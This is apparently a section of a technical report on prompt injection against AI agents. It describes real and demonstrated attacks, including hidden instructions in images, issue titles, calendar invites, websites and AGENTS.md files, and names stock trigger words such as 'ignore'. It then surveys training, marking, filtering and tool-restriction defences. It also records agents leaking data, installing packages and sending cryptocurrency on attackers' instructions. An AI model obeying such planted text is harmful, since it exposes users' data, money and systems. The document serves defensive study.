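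TrendAI hid text in the image, written to look like a note about an incomplete record. When the agent read the text, it looked up other customers' recent passports and copied their details into a field of the attacker's record. The page for checking that record then showed those details to the attacker.

The hidden text described the desired result without naming a tool. The agent worked out from its task and the available functions that it would need to query the database and then write to it. This is only one example, but it shows that an attacker can get a sequence of calls this way.

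TrendAI then generated 200 versions of the text and tried each on 13 models, 2,600 runs in total. It reports that most major vendors had at least one model that disclosed some or all of the requested data in response to at least one version. Park describes the attack as "reproduced across 13 frontier models", which suggests more than this result shows. TrendAI's description would fit a model that failed once in 200 attempts as well as one that failed in most of them.

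TrendAI attributes this to the agent having more access than the customer. The customer could see only one record, while the agent that processed the customer's document could read and change everyone's. To copy details from one passport, the agent needed to write to one record and didn't need to read any others.

The agents in the GitHub, token and passport demonstrations disclosed the data in a pull request, a support comment and a form field, respectively. The agents normally wrote in these places, and the attacker could read them, so no agent needed email or a web browser. A builder who checks whether an agent combines private data, untrusted text and outbound channels should therefore count such places as outbound channels.

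### Tool calls that wait for a later message

In these demonstrations, the agent acted soon after it read the attacker's text. In delayed tool use, the attacker's text contains an instruction to act only when something else happens, such as the user's next message. This is possible because retrieved text usually stays in the prompt for later turns.

In 2025, Ben Nassi and colleagues showed that instructions in a calendar invitation could make Gemini, Google's AI assistant, operate devices in the user's home. Outsiders can write and send such invitations, and Gemini read them while helping the user. In some versions of the attack, Gemini operated the devices only after the user had sent another message.

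The delay could defeat a safeguard that is strict only right after an agent reads outside text. By the time Gemini calls the tool, the latest text in its prompt is the user's message, so a check based on timing might treat the call as the user's request even if the message had nothing to do with the device. To catch this, the harness would have to check whether the user's message asked for the action.

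### Cline's publishing credentials

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of users. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a separate AI agent to sort issues on Cline's GitHub repository. This agent used Claude and ran in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software projects. It started whenever someone opened an issue, with standing instructions to analyze the issue and respond.

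In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of what followed, Rizwan (2026) says that any GitHub user could start the agent and that it could run shell commands. In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan adds that the harness inserted the issue's title directly into the prompt alongside the maintainers' instructions. The title therefore had no tool tag, so even a model that always respected role tags could not have used them to tell the title from the maintainers' instructions.

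Khan tested the attack in a copy of the repository. He wrote a title that looked like an error message and included an instruction to install a package. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, installed it in every attempt. The installation automatically ran code that the model had no chance to inspect.

The agent's job had limited GitHub permissions. It could read Cline's code but not change it, and it had no access to the credentials for publishing new versions. However, it shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test releases. A cache stores files so that later jobs don't have to download them again. Khan describes how an attacker could use it to reach the credentials:

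1. The attacker opens an issue, and its title leads the agent to install a package that runs the attacker's code.
2. This code fills the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of useless data, which makes GitHub delete older files.
3. The code then saves altered files under the names that the nightly release job expects.
4. The release job loads these files, and the attacker's code runs with access to the publishing credentials.

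Only the installation in the first step requires the language model to make a decision. The rest is a conventional software attack, and a single issue could start the sequence. The stolen credentials would also work for Cline's regular releases, because the registries did not require separate permission to publish them.

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach the company several more times. He got no substantive response, so he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and the exposed token kept working.

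On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. This version also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers. It remained the current version for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), from the grith.ai blog, reports about 4,000 downloads in that time. Fewer than 4,000 machines may have been affected, since one machine can download a package more than once.

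According to Rizwan, the attacker changed nothing else in the package, OpenClaw was a legitimate program and nobody took user data. The attack still had confirmed effects, because people received software they had not agreed to install. But nobody has fully proved that the attacker got the token through the AI agent.

Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used the agent to steal the credentials. He says that a third party used the exposed token, but doesn't say how they obtained it. Khan found signs of cache tampering in nightly jobs that failed between 31 January and 3 February. He considered the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but wrote that the original route was unclear.

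The best evidence for the agent's involvement comes from Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). Using an AI research tool, he searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January. Someone had opened it on Cline's real repository and used the title to ask the agent to install a package from the attacker's copy of the code. The wording closely matched Khan's tests, which had been visible in a public repository. The attacker closed the issue and changed its title about five minutes later.

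Khan also received an anonymous email on 10 February from someone who claimed to have working Cline credentials. Together, the recovered issue, the tampered cache and this email make the agent's role likely. But none of these accounts includes a log of the agent acting on the title on 28 January or of the token leaving the release job. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* is suitably cautious in saying that an unknown actor "reportedly exploited" the agent.

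Bargury suspects that the attacker was a bug-bounty hunter, someone who looks for security flaws in exchange for rewards. The same account had targeted a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for such researchers, and the altered Cline package contained no malware. Bargury did not identify the person, so this motive is plausible but unconfirmed.

Cline has since removed its AI issue-sorting jobs, which Rizwan compares to giving every GitHub user shell access. It says any future version will be read-only and have no shell access. It also stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that links each release to a specific job and version of the code.

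### A wallet that accepted a chatbot's reply as an order

The theft from a wallet linked to Grok caused a larger documented loss. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. Bankrbot is a payment bot that can send cryptocurrency when someone asks it to in a public post. Its operator, Bankr, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot, including Grok's.

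According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, an attacker posted a message in Morse code, and Grok translated it into English in a public reply. The translation mentioned Bankrbot and included a request to send tokens to an address the attacker controlled. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and, on 4 May 2026, sent 3 billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB, then worth between $155,000 and $200,000.

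The attacker had deleted the original post before CryptoSlate could examine it, so its details come from other people's descriptions. CryptoSlate reports that a membership token in Grok's wallet had given it wider transfer privileges before the attack. The transfer appears on a public blockchain, and Bankrbot announced it. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) also records the theft as actual harm, but its text is AI-generated and adds little independent confirmation.

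The attacker in this case wrote to Grok directly, rather than placing orders in a web page for a personal assistant to read. Grok may have done nothing more unusual than decode a puzzle. The harm came when Bankrbot read Grok's reply. Grok's account had the authority to spend from the wallet, but an outsider had chosen the words it posted. Bankrbot could tell which account had posted the order but not who had chosen its contents.

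A developer at Bankr said an earlier version of the bot had ignored all replies from Grok for this reason. The company left this protection out when it rewrote the bot. It has since added a stronger block on Grok's account and reminded wallet owners that they can turn off payments ordered through replies on X. The developer said 80% of the money had been returned and Bankr would discuss the rest with the token's community.

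Blocking Grok closes this route, but another automated account could repeat a stranger's words in the same way. CryptoSlate recommends limits that don't depend on who wrote the post, such as a maximum payment and a list of approved recipients. A list that didn't include the attacker's address would have stopped this transfer even though the order came from the right account.

### Traps on websites and in downloaded files

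Other attackers have placed instructions where any agent might find them. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, Mascellino (2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes one of these sites in detail.

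The website claimed to offer a Python library and used popular search terms to attract developers and their agents. Human visitors saw a request to buy a "developer key". Outside the visible area, the page also contained step-by-step instructions and code for an agent to pay the fee. The fee was 0.0012 ether, a few dollars at most. A Zscaler director suspects that the attackers kept it small to stay below agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts.

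Zscaler tested the page in a sandbox on an agent that helped developers with coding problems and had web browsing and payment tools. The agent made the payment when running on 4 of the 26 models tested: Meta's Llama 3.2 and 3.3, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Flash. The attacker's real wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount on the website, so there is good evidence that someone tried to steal from agents but no confirmed victim of this page.

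A payment trap is also harder to recognize than a request to send data to a stranger. Developers sometimes have to buy a key before they can use a library, so an agent might treat the fee as part of its task. A spending limit alone would not help much, since a payment this small could fall within it. The harness would need to check whether the user had agreed to buy anything from this seller.

TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports an attempt that used a file instead of a web page. The security company Forever Security found a file named AGENTS.md in the downloads folder of a customer's computer. Coding agents look for files with this name because developers use them to give agents instructions about a project. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions to install malware and send out session tokens,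 which can give an attacker access to a user's accounts.

Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did any meaningful damage. It reproduced the attack with Codex and Claude Code. The researchers couldn't establish how the file reached the folder, but they assume that a compromised website made the browser download it. Some browsers save certain kinds of file without asking the user.

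The agent is designed to treat AGENTS.md as instructions, so it isn't confusing data with a command here. The mistake is to trust a file because of its name and location when a website may have put it there. The researchers therefore say there is no bug for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch. They advise users not to start an agent in the downloads folder, to read any instruction file they didn't write, and to keep approval prompts and sandboxes on.

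### The cases compared

The last column names a check that would have interrupted each attack. In several cases others would have worked too.

| Case | Source of the text | Tool used | Side effect | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub (demonstration) | Issue on a public repository | Reading repositories and opening pull requests | Private data became public | Limit on which repositories the agent could use for this request |
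| Read-only database (demonstration) | Customer's support ticket | Database queries | Login tokens appeared in a comment | No access to the token table, and a read-only setting that worked |
| Support-ticket agent (demonstration) | Support ticket from a public form | Database queries | Encrypted customer email addresses | Permission to change only the ticket's priority |
| Passport check (demonstration) | Hidden text in an uploaded image | Database queries | Other customers' details appeared in the attacker's record | Access limited to the current customer's record |
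| Gemini (demonstration) | Calendar invitation | Home device controls | Devices operated without the user's request | Comparison of the action with the user's latest message |
| Cline (real attack, agent's role likely but unproven) | Title of a GitHub issue | Shell commands | Probable theft of a token, then an unauthorized release | No shell access for an agent that strangers could start |
| Grok's wallet (real attack) | Chatbot's public reply to an attacker's post | Cryptocurrency transfer | Loss of tokens worth at least $150,000, most later returned | Approved recipients and a payment limit |
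| Fake Python library (real attempt, no confirmed victim) | Hidden text on a website | Cryptocurrency payment | Payments in sandbox tests only | User's agreement to buy from this seller |
| Planted AGENTS.md (real attempt, stopped early) | File in the downloads folder | Shell commands | No meaningful damage reported | Confirmation that the user or a trusted developer wrote the file |

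## Making the model less likely to obey what it reads

Most of the checks missing from those cases would have acted outside the model. Other defences change the model or the text it receives, so that a planted instruction is less likely to cause a tool call. Developers can train the model to give less weight to instructions in tool results, mark outside text to distinguish it from the user's words, or filter the text before the model reads it.

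### Training a ranking of instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) proposes training models to rank instructions by source, with the system prompt first, then the user, then the model's own earlier output, and tool results last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it serves the same goals as the instructions above it ("aligned"), and ignore it if it conflicts with them or is unrelated to them ("misaligned"). It should refuse only when it has no other way to proceed.

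The researchers made training examples for both aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different levels. They then trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if the lower-ranked text were absent. To cover web pages, they trained a second model to write injections that confused the first, added these to search results, and kept the answers from before the injections as the correct ones.

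*The Instruction Hierarchy* tested this training on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its scores are out of date. Resistance to attacks rose by up to 63% on the main tests. The training data left out injections in the results of tools other than the browser, but resistance to those improved too. A system prompt that only explained the ranking of instructions worked much less well. The trained model kept its general ability but refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks.

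Wallace and colleagues' definition allows a web page to contain an aligned instruction, such as a link telling the reader to click for the score of the game the user asked about. In training, however, they treated every instruction found while browsing or using tools as misaligned. They list this as something to refine, and they leave open whether models can become robust enough for high-stakes agents. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2026 paper, extends the ranking to five levels and treats violations near the top as more severe, but a finer ranking still doesn't determine which instructions in a tool result serve the user's task.

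The ranking also depends on the harness labelling text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to follow the ranking gives more weight to any text under a privileged tag. Cline's harness put issue titles written by strangers among the maintainers' instructions, so this training could have made the attack there more effective.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

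*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) separates commands from data in a language model's input, an idea used earlier in phone networks and databases. Early payphones sent commands and voices over the same line, and callers could get free calls by playing a 2,600 Hz tone into the handset. Phone companies eventually separated the two. Databases had a similar problem with user input that contained commands, and the solution was to send the command and the values separately.

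The first of StruQ's two parts is ordinary software that receives the instruction and the data separately and joins them with reserved tokens. It deletes any text in the data that would produce one of these tokens, and repeats this until none is left, because deleting one can join the text on either side into another.

The second part is training, in which the researchers leave half the examples unchanged. In the other half, they alter only the examples that come with data, since an example without data has nowhere to put an injection. They add an extra instruction from another example to that data, sometimes preceded by a fake reply that makes the first task look finished. The correct response is always to ignore the extra instruction.

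On two models with 7 billion parameters, hand-written attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time, and the quality of ordinary answers barely changed. But GCG, an automated attack that uses the model's gradients to search for an effective string of characters, still succeeded 58% of the time on one model, down from 97%.

A database never interprets a separately supplied value as a command, but a model trained with StruQ still might. Although StruQ's software can guarantee that an outsider won't produce the reserved tokens, only training makes the model treat the two channels differently, as with role tags. Chen and colleagues say that a secure system must not follow instructions in the data "under any conditions", and they acknowledge that StruQ isn't fully secure.

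### Training against the attacker's answer

StruQ's training makes the right answer more likely, but a language model can produce so many different answers that this doesn't necessarily make the one the attacker wants much less likely. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In one example, the instruction is to write a Python function, and the data contains a description of the function and a question about whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected answer is about dinosaurs.

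For an input *x* and an answer *y*, let *r*(*y*) measure how much more likely the answer has become since training began:

*r*(*y*) = log P_trained(*y* | *x*) − log P_original(*y* | *x*)

Training then minimizes this loss:

Loss = −log σ(β [*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)])

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from its original behaviour. The loss falls as the gap between the two answers grows. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the strongest automated attacks succeeded in 8% of cases, compared with 45% under StruQ and 97% with no defence. The model showed no loss in general helpfulness.

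The six researchers who developed SecAlign had measured helpfulness on single requests without tools. Four of them later tested it on agents. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that with SecAlign, the attack success rate for Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo was 0%, but benign utility fell from 59.8% to 6.2%, which made the agent nearly useless.

SecAlign's training always put the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned the shortcut of ignoring the last instruction in its input. In an agent's prompt, that instruction is often the user's request. When a user asked the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, the model returned an empty reply.

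Meta-SecAlign makes two changes. It puts about half of the simulated injections at the start of the data, and it takes the training answers from the model itself instead of from an older one. With only one of these changes, utility on AgentDojo was 15.5%. With both, it was 84.5%, and the attack success rate was 1.9%, compared with 14.7% for the original model. The increase in utility over the original seems specific to this Llama model. On three other models, the same training lowered utility by one or two percentage points, a small loss given that it cut the attack success rate on Qwen3.6-27B from 26.7% to 2.2%.

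These AgentDojo attacks used fixed wording. In a separate test on text tasks, GCG, which searches for wording that works, still succeeded against the 70B model in 47.1% of cases. GCG needs the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for a closed model, but Chen and colleagues also cite successful attacks that use other kinds of search. They conclude that prompt injection "is not solved".

Their defence also assumes that the harness can identify which text to trust, so it can't help when the agent has to work this out, as with the AGENTS.md file that appeared in a downloads folder. Resistance to attacks in one setting may not carry over to another. In their tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 followed 0.2% of attacks on AgentDojo but 52.6% on SEP, a benchmark that adds an instruction to the data for an ordinary text task.

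### Marking outside text

Most builders of agents don't have the access to the model that training requires, but they can mark outside text by changing how it looks. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested three ways of doing this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). In each, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

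- **Delimiting** puts a symbol before and after the text.
- **Datamarking** puts a special character between all the words, so that the marking continues throughout the text.
- **Encoding** converts the text into a format such as base64, which represents it as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The model has to decode it while doing the task.

The test used 1,000 artificial documents that told the model to reply with a single keyword. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiters cut the attack success rate from about 60% to about 30%. Datamarking lowered it to 3.1% in a summarization task, and encoding lowered it to 0%. The models date from 2023, the attack was simple, and the test involved no tool calls.

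Datamarking didn't reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four language benchmarks, but encoding did, because the model made mistakes decoding the text. GPT-4 handled encoded text well. An agent might also have trouble copying an exact file name or address out of marked text, which these benchmarks didn't test.

An attacker who learns which delimiters the builder uses can add a closing delimiter and make the rest of the text appear to be outside the marked area. To prevent this, a builder can choose a character that doesn't occur in normal text and delete it from incoming documents, but the model may still respond to a close imitation.

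Datamarking may work by garbling certain phrases more than by labeling untrusted text, as its designers intended. Google's version inserts a marker every eight characters in the sender, subject and body of an email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that this works mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an attack. According to the paper, the method will probably work poorly in some languages.

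The evidence for delimiters is even weaker in agents. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) tested delimiters on AgentDojo with three open models. The delimiters reduced the success rate of the strongest attack by only 3 to 9 percentage points. Repeating the user's request after each tool result worked better, but more than a tenth of attacks still succeeded.

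### Filtering what the agent reads

A filter is a separate program that scans each tool result before the agent's model receives it. It is usually a small classifier that gives the text a risk score, and the harness withholds text that scores above a threshold. Filtering is difficult because harmless text is also full of instructions.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to get a downloaded project running. The steps in the project's setup guide are to install three packages, run a script and copy a sample settings file. A stranger wrote these steps and they require tool calls, but the user wants the agent to follow them. Now suppose an attacker adds a step to upload the completed settings file, including its passwords, to an outside address.

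Filtering out all instructions would remove the whole guide, while filtering for suspicious phrases might miss the added step, which can be worded as politely as the others. To pick out that step, the filter has to check it against what the user asked for, which doesn't include sending out passwords. Even that may not be enough. In the Cline case, the attacker told the agent to install a package, which is a normal step in a setup guide. The instruction was harmful because of whose package it was, and it had nothing to do with the agent's job of sorting issues.

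Hines and colleagues describe a related problem they call accidental injection, in which a model acts on instructions that an honest author wrote for human readers. A filter trained to recognize malicious text might miss these instructions.

*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) measured how often a classifier mistakes harmless text for an attack. The researchers used NotInject, a collection of 339 harmless texts containing words such as "ignore" and "cancel" that often appear in attacks. A classifier trained on two large attack collections flagged 65.2% of the harmless texts. After the researchers added similar harmless examples to its training data, it flagged 0.6% and became only slightly worse at detecting attacks in one of the collections. But the added examples also came from NotInject, so the false-alarm rate could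 be higher on other kinds of harmless text.

New attacks are a harder problem. Hashmi and colleagues trained and tested a classifier on more than 460,000 submissions to a public challenge in which people attacked an email assistant in two phases. The classifier predicted which submissions would lead to a tool call. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of attacks it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. The classifier scored 0.527 when they mixed the submissions and tested on a random sample, but only 0.077 when they trained it on the first phase and tested it on the second. Tool calls were rarer in the second phase, which probably explains part of the drop, but a classifier trained only on earlier attacks is clearly unreliable against later ones.

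### Passing on only the fields a task needs

A harness can give the model less text instead of trying to recognize attacks. Yu and colleagues observe that tools often return more than the agent needs. An agent looking up someone's email address may also receive their phone number, a description and a comments field where an attacker can write.

In one method, the model first describes the data it expects from a tool call, including its format and any limits, such as an age between 0 and 120. After the tool runs, a language model extracts only the data that fits this description, and the agent never receives the rest. An instruction hidden in an unrequested comments field is dropped along with the comments.

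This doesn't work when the agent needs a long text, such as an email to summarize. In these cases, a second step gives the text to a language model and checks whether the model responds with a tool call. If it does, the harness either rejects the text or has the model remove the words that caused the call. The setup guide would probably fail this check even without the attacker's addition, since following it requires tool calls.

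The table shows results on AgentDojo for two of the three models. The attack success rates are for AgentDojo's standard "important message" attack.

| Defence | gpt-oss-120b, benign utility | gpt-oss-120b, attack success | Qwen3-32B, benign utility | Qwen3-32B, attack success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 61.9% | 26.5% | 83.5% | 29.8% |
| Delimiters | 70.1% | 23.3% | 80.4% | 25.1% |
| User's request repeated | 69.1% | 14.8% | 77.3% | 16.9% |
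| Classifier | 39.2% | 4.1% | 37.1% | 6.3% |
| Parsing, then tool-call check | 48.5% | 0.5% | 45.4% | 0.1% |

Parsing with the additional check nearly eliminated these attacks, but Qwen3-32B then completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks as before. Yu and colleagues found that the check often mistook normal data for an attack and removed information the agent needed. With parsing alone, Qwen3-32B completed more of the ordinary tasks, 63.9%. The classifier, an existing one from the company Protect AI, stopped fewer attacks than the combined method and left the agent completing fewer ordinary tasks.

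Parsing also fails when the attacker supplies a value instead of an instruction. If a user asks the agent to send a payment to a doctor, a planted note can give the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The address has the right format and is the kind of data the agent requested, so the parser passes it on. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that AgentDojo mostly tests for unauthorized tool calls. They also tested only fixed attacks. Since a language model does the parsing, an attacker could try to write text that misleads the parser.

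### What developers report in 2026

Developers of leading models combine several of these methods and publish some of their test results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, uses a benchmark to compare models from several companies. TechFeed reports that Anthropic built the benchmark with the security company Gray Swan and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. It has 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating graphical interfaces, and draws on 1,130 attacks. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly.

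The table gives the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
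| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic helped design the test and its models did best, so an independent repetition would be valuable. It is unclear whether safeguards outside the models were on. The comparison predates GPT-6 Astra, whose system card OpenAI published in September.

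The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be:

P(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For Opus 5, this gives about a 3% chance of success within 15 attempts, a little above the reported 2.0%. Real attempts aren't independent, since some scenarios withstand every attack and others are easy to exploit. Still, trying repeatedly clearly helps the attacker.

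Results also vary with the agent's task. According to VentureBeat, when Anthropic tested the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Added safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%.

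Other safeguards have reduced successful attacks much more. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives May 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.8. When the model wrote out its reasoning before acting, 31.5% of hijacking attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them, so most of the protection in that test came from outside the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded across 129 scenarios.

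OpenAI's figures are harder to compare. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks directly from the user, but failed more often against attacks through tools and outside content. According to VentureBeat, the tests in the system card for GPT-5.5, released in April, used only known attacks on the model's connections to other services. A good score on those tests shows that a model resists attacks its developer has already seen.

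### Can a low success rate be enough?

Some developers think these methods can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that the attack success rate falls to "~0" when Opus 5's training is combined with probes for injections and Claude Code's Auto Mode. His claim is about the combined layers, not training alone, and one of those layers restricts what the agent can execute.

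Making a model more resistant to instructions in retrieved text may be worthwhile even if it sometimes fails, since people already rely on imperfect spam filters and browser warnings. Training like Meta-SecAlign's adds no computation when the agent runs, and it can help where nobody has written a suitable rule. For example, no one could list in advance the packages that every setup guide may ask for. A more resistant model may also be less likely to follow an instruction to slant a summary, which a check on tool calls wouldn't catch.

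The opposing view is that a defence that works most of the time shouldn't decide whether a tool call may run. At a success rate of 0.2%, 100,000 attempts like those in the benchmark would produce about 200 successes, and attackers can repeat whatever works. The rate could also be higher for an attack adapted to the defence. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved. Similarly, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

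The stronger objection is that a trained model still decides what to do after reading the attacker's text, so an attacker can change the outcome with better wording. If the harness permits payments only to approved recipients, no wording on a web page can add another. Such rules can have flaws too, as in the supposedly read-only database server, but fixing a flaw stops every attack that depends on it, however the attacker phrases it.

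Whether a resistant model is enough protection depends on what the agent can do. It may be enough for an agent that only drafts replies for its user to edit. But if an agent can empty a wallet or publish private files, a single successful attack could do more harm than all the blocked attempts would have, so its builder needs a limit that works even when the model obeys the attacker.

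## Choosing the tools and the plan before outside text is read

The simplest limit of this kind is to leave a tool out. An agent without a payment tool can't pay anyone, whatever instructions a web page contains. Other methods keep the tool but set how the agent may use it before the attacker's text enters the prompt. All of these methods require the builder to know what the agent reads and what it can change.

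### Listing sources and tools

A builder can start by listing every source the agent reads and who can write to it, as well as every tool and its side effects. For the agent that sends the quarterly report to Alice, the list might look like this.

| Tool | Text it brings in | Who can write that text | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search files | File names and excerpts | Anyone who can save to the shared drive | None |
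| Open file | Contents of the file | Anyone who can edit the file | None |
| Read inbox | Emails | Anyone who has the user's address | None |
| Look up contact | Names and addresses | The user, and any app that adds contacts | None |
| Send email | Confirmation | The mail software | A message leaves the company |
| Share file | Confirmation | The file software | More people can open the file |
| Delete file | Confirmation | The file software | The company may lose the file |

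The third column is easy to get wrong. Bankrbot, for example, took orders from Grok's account, but strangers could choose the words Grok posted.

Side effects can also be hard to spot. A tool that appears only to read web pages can send private data to whoever runs a site, because the address it requests can contain that data. Willison (2025) gives the same warning in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* about loading an image and showing the user a link to click. If this agent could open web pages, that tool would need an entry in the last column.

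The list shows which tools and permissions the agent doesn't need. Microsoft's incident response team advises builders to turn off the "Allow all" setting on MCP connections and enable only the tools an agent needs.

Sometimes a narrower tool is better than none. TrendAI's ticket-sorting agent, for example, could have had a tool that sets the current ticket's priority to one of a few allowed values, instead of one that runs any database query.

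*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter version called the action selector. The model translates a request into one of a few predefined actions, such as linking to a customer's latest order, and never receives the result. Text in a tool result therefore can't affect the agent, but the agent also can't answer questions about what it found.

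### Combinations to avoid

Tools that are fairly safe separately can be dangerous together. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can put instructions in the content that get the agent to send the private data to them. GitHub's MCP server provided all three capabilities in Invariant Labs' demonstration.

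Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found attacks of this kind. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel the data left through. But someone who combines tools from several MCP servers may create the same problem, which no vendor would be able to fix.

The trifecta describes the theft of data, and agents can do other kinds of damage. TrendAI's ticket-sorting agent encrypted customers' email addresses without sending anything out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such cases too. It recommends that an agent working without supervision have no more than two of these properties in one session:

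- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

Meta illustrates its rule, which limits an agent to two of three properties, with an imaginary email assistant. If the assistant has private data and can send email, it reads only emails from trusted senders. If it reads untrusted emails and can send email, it has no private data, perhaps because it runs in a test environment. If it reads untrusted emails and has private data, it can send email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. This last version can still send email, so in practice the rule permits all three properties if the builder restricts one of them enough.

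The quarterly report agent has all three. It reads files that other people can edit, some of those files are private, and it sends email. Under the rule, it would need a list of trusted recipients or the user's approval. A list that included Alice but not the stranger would stop the copy to the stranger. However, an attacker could still try to send a private file to someone else on the list.

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent misleading answers, that users may approve actions blindly, and that the rule works poorly for background agents, which have nobody to approve their actions. Builders can also misjudge which properties an agent has. Cline's issue-sorting agent read strangers' text (A) and ran shell commands (C) but had no publishing credentials, so its builders could have thought it had only those two properties. However, the cache it shared with the release job probably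 gave an attacker a way to reach those credentials.

### Withdrawing tools after the agent has read something

An agent's tools can also change during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web without access to private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state more generally that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

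A harness could enforce this by recording when the first untrusted observation enters the prompt and refusing every call with side effects from then on. The restriction has to last as long as the text stays in the prompt, because a planted instruction can tell the agent to wait before acting. Meta's rule therefore requires a new session with a fresh context before an agent can use a combination that would otherwise break the rule.

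Withdrawing tools once an agent has read outside text suits an agent that reads web pages and then writes a summary for its user, but the quarterly report agent would lose its email tool as soon as it searched the shared drive. Assistants often have to read before they act, so a blanket withdrawal of tools would stop much of their work.

### Letting the model choose its tools first

A tool filter removes only the tools that the current task doesn't need. In the version that Debenedetti and colleagues tested on AgentDojo, the model gets the user's request and the list of tools, and names the tools it will need before it reads any outside text. The harness then disables the others. If the user asks for a summary of her emails, the model might name only the tool that reads them.

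With this filter, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 7.5% of cases. The rate without a defence is 47.7% in one of the paper's tables and 57.7% in another, but the reduction is large either way. Debenedetti and colleagues attribute the reduction to the many test cases in which the user's task only requires reading while the attacker's goal requires writing or sending.

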